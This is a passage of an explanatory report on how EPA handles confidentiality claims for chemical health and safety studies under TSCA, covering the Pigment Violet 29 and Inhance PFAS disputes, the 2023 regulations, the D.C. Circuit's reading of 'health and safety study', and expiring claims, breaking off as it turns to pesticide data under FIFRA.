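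Frank Pallone, who chaired the House committee that oversees EPA, asked the agency about the studies on January 30, 2019. EPA (2019) replied on February 15 that it had found no company or other entity in the United States that had the full reports, so it could not use its TSCA powers to get them. It had therefore asked the European companies to send the reports voluntarily, and had told them they could claim confidentiality under its general regulations on business information, which are separate from section 14.

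This led EPA to take the new position that a company that volunteers a study does not submit it under TSCA, so section 14(b)(2), which applies to studies "submitted under" the Act, does not cover it. EPA conceded that the draft had been wrong to describe the reports as TSCA CBI, but did not concede that it had to release them. It would use its general regulations, which contain no special rule for health studies, to decide whether to do so.

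EPA's reading has some support in the text, and it is consistent with section 14(a), which also protects only information that EPA obtains under TSCA. But EPA wanted the studies for an evaluation that TSCA required, and a company that sends a study for that purpose might reasonably be said to submit it "under" the Act, even if the Act does not compel it to. Section 14(b)(2) also has a second part, which covers information that EPA has "otherwise obtained" from a health and safety study. That part does not repeat the words "submitted under", and EPA did not discuss it in its letter.

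Suppose that an American manufacturer and its German competitor hold copies of the same rat study. Under EPA's reading, the public can have the results if EPA orders the American company to hand over its copy, but may get only a summary if the German company provides its copy at EPA's request. EPA can demand existing studies only from those within its jurisdiction, so companies that keep their reports abroad have an advantage regardless of what the reports contain.

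EPA could have avoided the problem by requiring new tests under section 4, as the Environmental Protection Network urged, before deciding that the pigment was safe. EPA would have received the results under the Act, so the disclosure rule would have applied to them.

### What EPA released, and when

EPA released all 24 reports on March 22, 2019 (EPA 2019). By then, the companies had dropped most of their confidentiality claims. EPA reviewed and accepted the remaining claims and redacted the information they covered. It released 15 reports in full and nine with redactions, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Releases 24 Study Reports Used to Develop Draft Risk Evaluation*.

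Public comments and pressure from EPA probably both contributed to the release. The Environmental Protection Network credited the comments, and the timing supports this, since the companies narrowed their claims after the groups protested and Pallone made inquiries. EPA had also begun asking the companies to justify their claims, and the 1990 pilot program had shown that companies readily back down when it does so.

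Nine of the 24 reports were partly redacted, but that count is a poor measure of how much information was missing. According to Environmental Defense Fund's *Round 2 on PV29 reveals even deeper flaws* (2019), EPA still withheld virtually all the data from a screening study of reproductive and developmental toxicity, on which the evaluation relied heavily. EDF considered EPA's new justification as illegal as the first.

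The choice between the two sets of regulations mattered because under section 14(b)(2), EPA could not have withheld counts of litters, fetuses and malformations, which are neither process information nor mixture proportions. But under the general regulations, a company can argue that the data themselves have commercial value. EPA had made this point about REACH studies in its letter to Pallone, and it is related to the industry's argument that foreign competitors could reuse a published study for free.

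The reports appeared 127 days after the draft. That is quick for a confidentiality dispute, but the Environmental Defense Fund had to file its formal comments, *Comments on Draft Risk Evaluation for C.I. Pigment Violet 29* (2019), on January 14, more than two months before the release. EPA promised to reopen the comment period so that people could respond to the studies. This restored much of the public's lost chance to comment, except on the material that was still redacted.

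The delay also affected plans for the scientific review. EPA intended to give the complete studies to its panel of outside scientific advisers, who would need clearance to see CBI. It scheduled about 28 hours of meetings for late January and early February 2019, including one hour closed to the public. Given the criminal penalties for willful disclosure, Denison asked what would happen if a panel member in an open session mentioned a detail that was in a report but not in its summary. EPA canceled the meetings when its funding lapsed during a government shutdown, and was still rescheduling them when it released the reports. Under the original plan, some independent scientists could have checked EPA's use of the studies, but the public would have had to trust the panel's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

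No outsider had a quick way to force disclosure. An outsider could enforce section 14(b)(2) through a FOIA request if the section applied. If EPA was right that it did not, the requester would have had to persuade a court that the reports were not confidential commercial information. Pallone could ask questions, but the letter he received gave an explanation without including any studies.

### Whether the risk finding changed

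EPA said on the day of the release that the studies did not change its proposed finding. It had read the complete reports before it wrote the draft, so publishing them could affect the evaluation only if an outside reader found something EPA had missed or misjudged.

In January 2021 EPA reversed its finding, concluding in its final evaluation that most uses of PV29 presented an unreasonable risk to workers. By then it had new data on how well the pigment dissolves and on the dust that workers might inhale, some of which it had ordered companies to produce. Critics had argued for both more testing and disclosure, and the testing explains the reversal more directly. PV29 was the first of the ten chemicals to receive a draft evaluation and the last to receive a final one, according to City-County Observer's *EPA Completes First 10 Risk Evaluations, Reaching Major Chemical Safety Milestone*,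 a reprint of EPA's announcement.

The case is therefore weak evidence that publishing a study corrects a regulator's mistake, but better evidence that a regulator can provisionally find a chemical safe and complete the public comment period on that finding while the main evidence is still secret.

### PFAS in fluorinated containers

The second dispute concerns Inhance Technologies, a Texas company that treats plastic containers with fluorine to keep pesticides, fuel and other contents from escaping through the walls. Inhance has done this since 1983 and says it treats more than 100 million containers a year. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group that has campaigned against the process, estimates 200 million.

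In September 2020 EPA learned that a mosquito insecticide contained PFAS, which it later traced to the container. EPA has explained that Inhance's process creates several PFAS, including perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), a persistent and toxic chemical, and that these PFAS can move from the plastic into the liquid inside.

EPA treated the by-products as a significant new use of the chemicals, which required advance notice under section 5. Inhance sent notices in December 2022, and a year later EPA ordered it to stop producing PFAS. The company challenged the orders in the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which voided them on March 21, 2024. The court held that a process already in use for decades could not be a new use, as reported in C&EN's *Inhance can continue to fluorinate plastic containers* (2024). EPA could still regulate the process under other parts of the Act.

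Meanwhile, EPA accumulated a large file of test results, which Inhance says it supplied under protest and marked as confidential.

### The request for Inhance's test results

PEER and the Center for Environmental Health (CEH), another advocacy group, filed a FOIA request with EPA on January 5, 2023. They asked for all tests of PFAS in the containers, any risk assessments, and documents on changes to the process that might affect PFAS levels. Most of what is publicly known about EPA's response comes from PEER and CEH's *Complaint* (2024), which gives the groups' side of the case but dates each exchange.

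The groups calculated that EPA's FOIA deadline was February 16, 2023, even with an extension for unusual circumstances. EPA first estimated that it would finish by August 3, 2023, then by December 1, and later by June 1, 2024. It released documents in four batches during 2023.

| Date in 2023 | Documents | What EPA withheld, according to the groups |
|---|---|---|
| June 15 | 3, including a subpoena and a notice of violation | No redactions mentioned |
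| July 20 | 10 | Parts of eight, apparently on testing and the fluorination process |
| October 26 | 198 | PFAS test levels in the vast majority |
| December 8 | 81 | PFAS test results in the vast majority, including all results for some plastic samples |

The groups received nearly 300 documents, but not the numbers they most wanted. They asked EPA to make a "class determination", a single decision that health and safety data of this kind could not be CBI. EPA's lawyers chose instead to review Inhance's submissions through the normal process, which would give the company a chance to justify its confidentiality claims.

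On December 1, 2023, EPA issued its orders against Inhance and found that the PFAS presented an unreasonable risk, which made the groups' request more pressing. The groups then invoked section 14(d)(3), which requires EPA to disclose even valid CBI when disclosure is necessary to prevent such a risk. The finding alone did not trigger this duty, because EPA could have reasoned that stopping production would protect people even if the test results stayed confidential. In March 2024, the court voided the orders and production continued, which made that reasoning much weaker.

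PEER and CEH sued EPA on February 15, 2024. On April 3, Judge James Boasberg allowed Inhance to join the case to defend its claims (docket, *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Environmental Protection Agency*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2024).

### Whether a PFAS measurement is a health study

The groups mainly argued that every test for PFAS in Inhance's containers was part of a health and safety study. They relied on EPA's regulations for collecting existing studies, which say the term should "be interpreted broadly". Those regulations count assessments of human exposure as health and safety studies. They also count monitoring data, but only when someone has aggregated and analyzed the data to measure exposure.

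In its *Complaint* (2025), filed after EPA had ruled, Inhance Technologies says it conducted the tests to improve its process. It says they show only how much PFAS the samples contained, not what PFAS do to people or the environment. The company cites the 2024 decision in which the appeals court in Washington read "health and safety study" as covering the evaluation of a chemical's effects, but not everything in the same document.

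Both positions are too broad. Measuring PFOA in a chip of plastic is not a study of health effects, and the purpose of Inhance's research program supports the company's description. But nobody can assess the danger of a container without knowing how much PFOA it contains or releases. According to the groups, attachments to one of Inhance's notices to EPA covered occupational exposure and a risk assessment. If a measurement supplied the exposure figure in that assessment, it is hard to see why it would not count as "underlying information", which Congress included in the definition. The case is weaker for a measurement that engineers used only to compare two machine settings. The answer may therefore differ from one spreadsheet to the next, which complicates a request covering hundreds of documents and helps explain why the groups wanted a single decision.

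The groups also argued that section 14(b)(3) covers other parts of the file, including Inhance's aggregated figures on the main uses of its containers and the number of containers in each category. That section removes protection from general information about production volumes and general descriptions of how people use a chemical or a product containing it. If the groups are right, the public could learn which kinds of product come in fluorinated containers without learning who Inhance's customers are.

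### EPA's decision and Inhance's lawsuit

EPA eventually asked Inhance to justify its confidentiality claims for 262 documents. It first allowed 15 days, then extended the deadline to October 14, 2024. Inhance defended its claims for all 262, but later submitted new versions of 66 documents with fewer redactions.

EPA ruled on February 28, 2025, almost 26 months after the FOIA request. It agreed to protect process information, testing and sampling procedures, and details about customers and their products. But it decided to release about 217 records in full or in part, including test data, results and conclusions.

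Inhance Technologies argues that the results indirectly reveal its process. The company keeps its fluorination times, pressures and temperatures secret, and it tested how PFAS formed under different conditions. It says competitors could use the results to learn its testing methods and priorities, see which changes had worked, and set a target for their own PFAS levels.

EPA replied that the results alone give no insight into the research program. It had also published its own tests of Inhance's containers, and thought competitors could gain no more from the company's data than from EPA's.

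EPA has the stronger argument on process information, provided that its redactions are thorough. A table that matched each PFAS level to a temperature and a treatment time would disclose the process. Without those settings, a competitor would learn only that Inhance had reached a certain level. Knowing that a result is achievable can be commercially useful, as it was for competitors who learned the name of a promising new chemical, but the competitor would still have to work out the method. EPA's comparison with its own published tests is less convincing, because Inhance tested many samples under conditions that EPA's tests may not have covered.

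Inhance also fears that rivals selling other kinds of barrier will use the numbers in their marketing, and that PEER and CEH will distort them. These fears are more about what customers will think of its products than about copying, and customers might have good reason to want the information.

The company also objects to the legal test EPA used. In 2019 the Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that information can qualify for FOIA Exemption 4 without proof of substantial competitive harm, if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Inhance says EPA therefore should not have rejected its claims for lack of such harm. But TSCA requires a company to state a reasonable basis for expecting substantial competitive harm, as Inhance acknowledges in the same complaint. Its stronger argument is that a "reasonable basis"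 is a low standard, which a company can meet without proving that the harm will occur.

EPA ruled only that Inhance had failed to show likely competitive harm, not on whether the records were health and safety studies. This let EPA avoid a difficult question about the definition, but it made the decision easier to challenge, because courts normally judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave. If the judge finds that Inhance met the low standard for showing harm, the groups' argument under section 14(b)(2), which EPA has not ruled on, could become decisive.

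Inhance asked EPA to reconsider its decision to release the data and offered more evidence. EPA answered that it had no procedure for reconsideration, and the company sued on April 2, 2025. The suit immediately helped Inhance because section 14(g) bars EPA from disclosing disputed information while such a case is pending, although EPA's regulations lift the bar if the court denies the company a preliminary injunction. Meanwhile, the groups' suit against EPA for withholding the same records was still before Judge Boasberg.

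Inside TSCA's *Court Faces Complex Suit Over Inhance's Bid To Preserve TSCA CBI Claim* (2025) reported on November 7, 2025, 34 months after the FOIA request, that Inhance had asked the court for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. PEER and CEH also lost a separate suit, which sought to make EPA act faster against the fluorination process and did not concern the test records. The district court dismissed it in December 2024, and on May 1, 2026, an appeals court ruled that the groups lacked standing, the right to bring the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Groups Lack Standing in PFAS-from-Plastics Case, DC Circuit Says* (2026).

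While the records stayed closed, the public had EPA's announcement that PFAS could leach from the containers and some tests the agency had published. But people could not compare those tests with the company's much larger set, see how levels varied between samples, or check whether Inhance had solved the problem. Inhance says that its research produced a "highly successful enhancement" that reduces PFAS formation, and that it has installed the improvement at every plant. The tests that could confirm this are among the records it wants to keep confidential.

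PEER and CEH could go to court to seek disclosure, and Inhance could go to court to prevent it, but delay favored the company. EPA had the results in time to use them in its review of the process. Section 14 sets no deadline for releasing a study once EPA has relied on it, and a company whose confidentiality claim EPA rejects can keep the results from the public longer by going to court.

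## The 2023 confidentiality rule and the court ruling on what counts as a study

In June 2023, EPA issued regulations for deciding confidentiality claims like the Inhance claims it ruled on in February 2025. The regulations carry out the 2016 amendments and gather most of EPA's procedures for TSCA claims into 40 CFR part 703. They also list contents of a report that EPA does not consider part of a health and safety study. EDF challenged the list in court because it thought the list let companies keep too much secret. The industry group ACC challenged a different provision that it said exposed trade secrets.

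### How a company makes a claim

A company must claim confidentiality when it submits the information. If it does not, EPA will not recognize a claim and may publish the information without further notice. The company must also certify that:

- it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential;
- no other federal law requires the information to be public;
- it has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure is likely to cause substantial harm to its competitive position;
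- it has a reasonable basis to believe that nobody could readily discover the information through reverse engineering.

Companies must also substantiate most confidentiality claims in writing. EPA asks what harm disclosure would cause, why the harm would be substantial, and why it is probable rather than just possible. The company must describe its precautions to keep the information secret and say whether it appears in any public document, such as a safety data sheet, an advertisement or a patent. The company can also claim these answers as confidential without justifying that claim, so outsiders may be unable to read its reasons.

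To keep a chemical's name confidential, a company must answer more questions. It must say whether competitors know the chemical is on the US market. If they do not, it must certify that it searched the internet and found no sign of the chemical on that market. It must also explain whether competitors could identify the chemical by analyzing a product or a factory's emissions, and whether the name would reveal confidential process information.

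The company must provide a public copy of each document, with only the information it claims is confidential removed. EPA will probably treat a copy as deficient if the company has removed all or nearly all of it. A generic name replaces a confidential chemical name, and in most cases it may hide only one element of the chemical's structure. "Substance A", which EPA received as a public name in 2012, would not be acceptable.

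Companies that submit health studies must also enter the data in a standard template from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), if a suitable one exists. They must still submit the full report where a TSCA rule or order requires it.

EPA estimated that the regulations would affect about 1,100 firms and add 2,945 hours of work in the first year, at a cost of $272,804. That is less than three hours and about $250 per firm. The estimate covers only what the regulations added, because Congress had already required companies to justify most claims.

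### How EPA decides a claim

EPA first checks whether the claim is complete. If the certification, the reasons, the public copy or the generic name is missing or inadequate, EPA notifies the company and holds the submission for up to ten business days. The hold also pauses any review period for the submission, so a company waiting to make a new chemical has a reason to respond quickly. If the company does not correct the problem, EPA resumes its review and may deny the claim.

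Some commenters wanted EPA to reject deficient submissions outright or publish the information immediately. EPA answered that immediate publication could lead to long lawsuits, and that a short pause would make information public sooner.

When EPA must review a confidentiality claim, it has 90 days to decide whether the claim is valid. It must review every claim that the identity of a chemical is confidential if the chemical is or has been on the market. Congress also required EPA to review at least a quarter of most other claims, and EPA generally does this by reviewing every fourth submission that contains them. A company that wrongly blacked out a table of results would therefore have about a three in four chance of avoiding this review, although EPA might notice the problem when it checked the public copy.

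EPA approves a confidentiality claim only if it meets several criteria, one of which is that no statute denies protection to the information. EPA applies the rule on health and safety studies under this criterion, so it must reject a claim for a study's results even if the company has kept them secret and would lose business if they were disclosed.

If EPA denies a confidentiality claim, it must give the company its reasons and wait 30 days before disclosing the information, which gives the company time to sue. EPA had proposed a formal process for reconsidering denials but dropped it from the final regulations after some commenters called it biased and open-ended. As a result, EPA had no such process when Inhance asked for one.

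EPA also reviews a claim when someone files a FOIA request for the information, when it has reason to believe the claim is invalid, or when it finds the chemical presents an unreasonable risk. Part 703 sets no 90-day deadline for these reviews. The request for Inhance's test results led to such a review, and EPA took almost 26 months to rule.

Most confidentiality claims expire after ten years. EPA must notify the company at least 60 days before a claim expires, and a company that wants an extension must request it at least 30 days before. The company can give new reasons or certify that its old ones are still true. If EPA has given notice and receives no request in time, it may publish the information without contacting the company again.

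### Manufacturing processes and mixtures

Congress exempted some kinds of information from both substantiation and routine review. They include specific descriptions of manufacturing processes and the full composition of a mixture, with the percentage of each ingredient. These two categories correspond to the two limits on the disclosure of health studies. The other exemptions cover marketing and sales information, the identities of suppliers and customers, specific uses, specific production volumes, and the names of chemicals not yet on sale. According to EPA's *CBI Claim Expiration*, confidentiality claims for exempt information do not expire after ten years.

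EPA therefore gives the least scrutiny to the details that a company may remove from a published study. A company that blacks out a reaction temperature must still certify its confidentiality claim. Unless EPA's form already marks the item as exempt, the company must also explain why the exemption applies. But it does not have to show at that stage that disclosure would harm its business.

The exemption probably spares EPA from handling many forms that explain why a secret recipe is valuable. It also gives companies an incentive to label too much as process information. Inhance, for example, argued that its PFAS test results indirectly revealed its process. If a company labeled similar results as process information, EPA might not examine the claim until somebody requested the document. A request ends the exemption, and EPA can then require the company to justify the claim.

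The substantiation exemption for processes is also narrower than the matching limit on disclosing health studies. Congress exempted companies from substantiating claims for specific information "describing" a process, but let them protect information in a health study that "discloses" one. A chemical's name might disclose a process to an experienced chemist without describing it. A company that wants to hide the name of a commercial chemical for this reason must substantiate its claim, and EPA must review it.

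### Studies that companies volunteer

In 2019 EPA said the rule on health studies did not cover the Pigment Violet 29 reports because European companies had sent them voluntarily. Under part 703, information can count as obtained under TSCA even if the company did not submit it in response to a TSCA requirement. For it to count, EPA must have authority under TSCA to collect it, and either EPA must use it to carry out the Act or someone must use it to meet a TSCA obligation. This provision was still in the eCFR in June 2026.

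EPA used the pigment studies in its risk evaluation, which would satisfy the requirement about use. But if EPA was right that its TSCA powers did not cover the reports, it lacked authority to collect them. In that case, a foreign company might still be able to submit a study voluntarily without losing confidentiality protection for it.

### What EPA does not consider part of a study

EPA accepts the definition of a health and safety study in its older regulations but excludes four groups of information, which J. J. Keller (2023) reproduces in full:

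- the submitting company's name, address and other identifying details, including the name of the laboratory if it belongs to the company or is closely affiliated with it;
- internal product codes, meaning code names that the company uses for the test substance or gives to the laboratory;
- names and contact details of laboratory staff, and names and other private information of people who took part in a study or were involved in a chemical incident;
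- information about product development, advertising or marketing plans, and costs and other financial data.

EPA based these exclusions on the phrase "underlying information" in the Act's definition. It understood "underlying" information to be information that something else is based on. For example, the results of a toxicity test are based on measurements but not on the name of the technician who recorded them. Most of the exclusions had appeared in earlier TSCA regulations.

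Some commenters asked for more exclusions. EPA refused because readers might sometimes need the information those exclusions would cover to interpret a study. It also rejected a proposal to let companies use a generic name for the chemical in any health study, because its longstanding policy was that the chemical's identity is always part of the study.

But EPA added that many confidentiality claims for chemical names in health studies would still be valid, because some names disclose a process or the proportions of a mixture. In 2010 it had expected to accept the process argument only when a name explicitly contained process information. The 2023 regulations don't include that test or a replacement, so companies can still argue that a name reveals a process without explicitly describing it.

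The exclusions remove information from the rule on health studies, but a company must still meet the usual conditions for keeping that information confidential. It must show, for instance, that revealing its connection to the chemical is likely to harm its competitive position. A company generally cannot hide the name of an independent laboratory. EPA (2023) explained that a laboratory's name can be confidential only if it would reveal a company's confidential connection to the chemical.

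### The whole report or the evaluation inside it

EDF asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the regulations on June 29, 2023. ACC and a trade association of fuel and petrochemical manufacturers filed a separate challenge on August 4. The court heard the cases together and decided them on December 20, 2024, as *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*. Judge Edwards wrote the opinion for the three-judge panel.

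Earlier that year, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court had told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation. The appeals court therefore had to decide what Congress meant by "health and safety study". A future EPA would have difficulty adopting EDF's definition by regulation, because the court held that the narrower definition is the best reading of the Act.

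EDF argued that a study is the whole report submitted to EPA. It relied on a dictionary that defines "study" both as a careful examination and as the published report of that examination. If Congress meant the report, everything in it, including the names of the company and its laboratory, would lose protection, except process information and mixture proportions.

Edwards held that a study is the evaluation of a chemical's effects, together with the data behind it. Congress had defined the term as a study "of any effect" of a chemical, which points to the subject being examined, and the words "including underlying information" add the data. In his view, Congress would not have used this language if it had meant every page of the document.

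#### The clause on mixed information

Edwards found support in section 14(b)(1), which says that protected information stays protected when it is mixed with unprotected information. He concluded that one document can contain both an unprotected evaluation and a protected fact, such as the manufacturer's name.

EDF argued instead that Congress included the clause to confirm that process information and mixture proportions stay protected when they appear in a health study. Edwards answered that section 14(b)(2) already protects those details, so EDF's reading would make the mixed-information clause redundant.

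That reply is less convincing than the argument from the definition, because Congress did not limit the clause to health studies. A company might submit a form with exact production volumes, which it can keep confidential, and a general description of a chemical's uses, which section 14(b)(3) leaves unprotected. The clause would protect the exact volumes even if EDF were right about health studies. The clause is therefore compatible with the court's definition but does not require it.

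#### Exclusions and exceptions

EDF also accused EPA of adding exceptions to the two that Congress had written. Edwards distinguished those exceptions from EPA's definition of a study. Congress needed exceptions to protect process information and mixture proportions because both can be part of a study, whereas EPA had identified information that was never part of one.

On the court's reading, the exclusions for company names and product codes provide no reason to withhold anything inside the study, so they don't support Duvall and Franz's argument that they left room for an exclusion covering chemical names. A company that wants to hide the tested chemical's name must either show that the name falls within one of the limits or challenge EPA's view that the name is part of the study.

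The court did not have to settle the dispute over names, but its opinion offers some support to both sides. Edwards described formulas as part of a study because they pertain to the evaluation, which helps those who want the name published. But in the opinion's background section, he wrote that a specific chemical identity can include information on the manufacturing process and raw materials. A company could cite that remark to argue that a name discloses a process.

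#### Purpose and earlier practice

Edwards also relied on a 2015 Senate report that described the amendments as a balance between protecting trade secrets and broadening access to information. This supports protecting some business information in a report but gives little guidance on which information to protect. EDF could have answered that the two limits already struck that balance.

The history of EPA's regulations is better evidence. EPA had applied similar exclusions since at least the early 1980s, and Congress did not change the substance of the provision on health studies when it rewrote section 14 in 2016. Courts often infer from such a choice that Congress accepted the agency's interpretation. By the same reasoning, Congress also accepted EPA's position that a chemical's identity is part of the study, since the regulations included that position.

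### Whether readers need the excluded facts

EDF warned that the exclusions would make it harder for the public to judge the strength and reliability of studies and to understand how people use a chemical and come into contact with it. Edwards accepted that the excluded information might be relevant to a chemical's effects in general, but he held that this did not make it part of a particular evaluation. He wrote that product information might offer clues about real-world effects without being part of a study of death rates among water fleas.

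This is a reasonable reading of the definition, and readers lose little from some of the exclusions. Someone checking a count of dead animals does not normally need to know what the test cost or how the company planned to advertise the product. Losing a product code can matter more, because a code that appears in two reports may show a reader that both concern the same test material, perhaps with different results.

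EDF's objection is strongest for laboratories. The exclusion applies when the company owns the laboratory or has close ties to it, which is also when readers have most reason to ask whether the work was independent. A redacted name suggests such a connection, because companies generally cannot hide the names of independent laboratories. But without the name, readers cannot look up the laboratory's other studies or check whether it has a record of poor work.

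EPA argued that the exclusions do not affect the public's ability to "access and interpret the study document". A reader with the methods and raw data can repeat the calculations, see whether untreated animals also died and judge whether the conclusions follow. But the data may not show whether the laboratory left out failed tests or recorded its observations carefully. Readers use a laboratory's identity and reputation to decide whether to trust its data, and they do not get that information under the court's definition.

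Despite the exclusions, EPA still sees the full report and can investigate the laboratory, but the public has to rely on EPA to do so. A requirement to state whether the company's own laboratory ran the test would meet part of EDF's objection without revealing any names, but neither the Act's definition nor part 703 includes such a requirement. The court held that EPA had adequately explained the balance it struck and did not have to answer every comment on the value of the withheld information.

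### The court's other rulings

EDF also lost its challenge over the confidentiality of new chemicals' names. EPA had dropped its requirement that, once sales began, a company renew and justify its claim that the name was confidential. The court agreed with EPA that the 2016 amendments do not end an existing claim's exemption from justification when the chemical reaches the market.

The next time a company reports the chemical's identity after sales begin, it must justify any new claim that the name is confidential, and EPA must review that claim. But as EPA explained, a notice that production has started does not reopen the confidentiality claims in the earlier premanufacture notice, which contains the health studies. A chemical could therefore be on sale while its name is still withheld from the public copy of its toxicity study. A FOIA request for the study can force EPA to review the claim.

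Finally, EDF objected to EPA's wording that it "may" publish unprotected information, because some earlier regulations had required automatic disclosure. The court rejected this argument too, because TSCA generally permits such disclosure without requiring it. EPA had explained that it wanted to decide when to publish, particularly when nobody seemed interested in the information.

ACC won its challenge, which concerned accession numbers. These are random six-digit numbers that EPA uses in public to refer to chemicals with confidential names. A company that buys such a chemical may know only its number. Under the 2023 regulations, if that customer filed a report without claiming the name as confidential, the manufacturer could lose protection for a name that the customer had never known. The court struck down this part of the regulations, noting that a customer might even want another company's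 secrets to become public. EDF did not file a brief defending that part.

### A water-flea report, item by item

Suppose a company makes a solvent and sells it in a cleaning fluid. The company's own laboratory tests the fluid on water fleas, small freshwater crustaceans used to measure toxicity. It puts 20 animals in each of five concentrations of the fluid and 20 in clean water, then counts the survivors after 48 hours. EPA requires the company to submit the report under TSCA. The table assumes that the company claims confidentiality for everything it can.

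| Item in the report | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dead fleas in each beaker | Study | These counts are the data on which the evaluation rests. |
| Temperature, oxygen and acidity of the water | Study | These are test conditions, not manufacturing conditions. |
| The concentration that killed half the fleas, and the author's conclusions | Study | They are the evaluation of the fluid's effects. |
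| Exact name of the solvent | Study, protected only if it discloses a process or mixture proportions | EPA treats chemical identity as part of every study. |
| Impurities found in the solvent | Study, protected only if they disclose the process | Impurities could have contributed to the deaths, but may also show how the company made the solvent. |
| Catalyst and reaction temperature used to make the solvent | Study but protected | They disclose a manufacturing process. |
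| Percentage of each ingredient in the fluid | Study but protected | The percentages are the proportions of a mixture. |
| Names of the company and its laboratory | Not study | EPA excludes company identity and affiliated laboratories. |
| The fluid's internal code, "CF-12" | Not study | EPA excludes internal product codes. |
| Name of the technician who counted the fleas | Not study | EPA excludes the names of laboratory staff. |
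| Cost of the test and plans to advertise the fluid | Not study | EPA excludes financial and marketing information. |

The company still needs a valid confidentiality claim for each business detail it withholds, including its own name. If the bottle's label already links the company to the fluid, the company will struggle to show that disclosing its name would cause harm. The technician's name is a matter of personal privacy rather than business confidentiality.

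Impurities are probably the hardest item to classify. A chemist might infer a starting material from a trace of it left in the solvent. But if an impurity killed the fleas, a reader unaware of it could blame the wrong chemical. Under the court's definition, the impurity data are part of the study because the evaluation depends on them. The Act still protects them from disclosure if they would reveal the process, even when they are useful to the reader. EPA might be able to release the impurity's name while withholding details that point to a particular reaction.

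EPA also scrutinizes some redactions more than others. When the company submits the report, it must give reasons for hiding its name, the internal code and the name of the solvent, but not for hiding the catalyst, the percentages or its advertising plans. EPA must review the claim to the solvent's name within 90 days, but it might never review the claims to the company's name and the code unless the report falls into its one-in-four sample or somebody requests it.

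A public copy that followed these categories would let a reader check the toxicity result and compare the test conditions with those of other studies. The reader would know which solvent was in the fluid, unless the company had a valid confidentiality claim for its name, but not how much. Because the fluid contains several ingredients, the reader could not work out the solvent's toxicity from this report alone, and the company would have to test the solvent separately to determine it.

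### Claims that began to expire in 2026

The first confidentiality claims made under the 2016 amendments reached the ten-year limit on June 22, 2026. EPA had published a list of claims due to expire by the end of July. *EPA Releases First List of Expiring TSCA CBI Claims*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, noted that the list gave case numbers but no company names, so companies had to compare it with their own records. EPA later added lists of the companies and chemicals concerned, and by May 29 it had extended the lists to claims expiring in August.

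EPA said in a January 2026 notice that it would give the required warning through public lists and might also contact companies through its electronic filing system. A company with outdated contact details could therefore miss its deadline even though EPA had given valid notice.

A confidentiality claim for a chemical's identity can expire sooner than a company expects. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claims Expiration Webinar* (2026) explains that each confidential chemical has a single expiry date, based on the first approved claim for it. If one company made that claim in 2016 and another submitted a study of the same chemical in 2024, its identity can lose protection for both companies in 2026.

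*EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*, by the law firm Steptoe, reported that EPA expected the process to affect several thousand submissions through the end of 2027. The number whose contents become public will depend on how many extensions companies request and how many EPA grants.

The results of a health study of a commercial chemical were never entitled to confidentiality, so the public should not have to wait for a claim to expire to see them. Expiry matters more for information outside the study, such as the name of the company or its laboratory, which the public may be able to see after ten years if the company does not renew its claim.

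### How many claims EPA approves

EPA's latest available figures count cases, each made up of a submission and its later amendments. EPA had identified 25,027 cases for review and reached final decisions in 10,693. It found that another 4,006 contained only exempt claims, and companies withdrew all their claims in 573 more.

| Final decision | Cases | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Approved all the claims under review | 6,483 | 61% |
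| Denied all the claims under review | 3,042 | 28% |
| Approved some and denied others | 1,168 | 11% |

EPA rejected at least one claim in about 39% of the cases it decided. It now decides many more claims than it did in 2005, when auditors found that it was reviewing about 14 a year. The figures do not show how many of the denied claims concerned health studies or how many involved paperwork mistakes.

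The number of decisions grew mainly between 2020 and 2024. EPA's *Statistics TSCA CBI Review Program* lists 1,581 final decisions in cases received by June 15, 2020, including 882 full approvals and 602 full denials. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* lists 6,333 full approvals and 2,846 full denials in cases received by October 1, 2024. The latest figures are only slightly higher, with 150 more approvals and 196 more denials. EPA sometimes corrects earlier figures, so these differences may not exactly match the number of new decisions.

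Outsiders have also had trouble learning why EPA approved a claim. EDF examined an earlier set of published decisions and found that 608 of 609 full approvals used the same sentence, which stated that the company had met the legal requirements and that its "substantiation adequately supported all CBI claims". Except for claims to chemical names, readers could not tell what kind of information EPA had agreed to protect. Explanations like these don't let anyone outside the agency check whether EPA is applying the definition of a study correctly.

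### Delayed studies and proposed legislation

EPA has also postponed collecting some existing studies. A December 2024 rule under section 8(d) requires companies to report unpublished health and safety studies. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reported in June that EPA had delayed this requirement until May 2027 and might propose changes to the rule before then.

EPA had also postponed its separate PFAS reporting rule. Companies were to begin reporting on January 31, 2027, or 60 days after final amendments to the rule took effect, whichever came first.

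Congress was considering changes to TSCA in 2026, and drafts circulated in the House and Senate. On November 16, *Recent Federal Developments for November 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, still referred to legislation as a prospect. An amendment could affect access to health studies by changing the definition in section 3(8), the two limits in section 14(b)(2) or the rules on substantiation. Unless Congress changes the definition, the appeals court's reading of "health and safety study" will still determine which parts of a report lose protection.

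## Pesticide test data and the Monsanto case

After the 2024 ruling, a company that gives EPA a toxicity study under TSCA may be able to withhold its own name and the cost of the test, but not the results. The strongest objection to publishing studies is that a competitor may be able to use a study it got for free to get its own product approved. The company that paid for the research would then have spent more than the company that waited. This can happen even if EPA removes every detail of the manufacturing process.

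Pesticide companies took this objection to the Supreme Court. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires a company to register a pesticide with EPA before selling it and to support the application with test data. In 1978 Congress opened most of the safety data to the public and set new terms for competitors' use of it. Monsanto, a chemical company based in Missouri, argued that the government was taking its property.

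### How later applicants pay for data

A company that wants to register a pesticide can submit its own studies or cite studies that another company has already given EPA. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021) explains when it needs permission and when it must pay:

- For ten years after EPA first registers a pesticide with a new active ingredient, other applicants need the owner's written permission to rely on the data supporting that registration.
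- Outside that exclusive period, applicants can rely on a study without permission, but they must offer to pay the owner if it submitted the study within the last 15 years.
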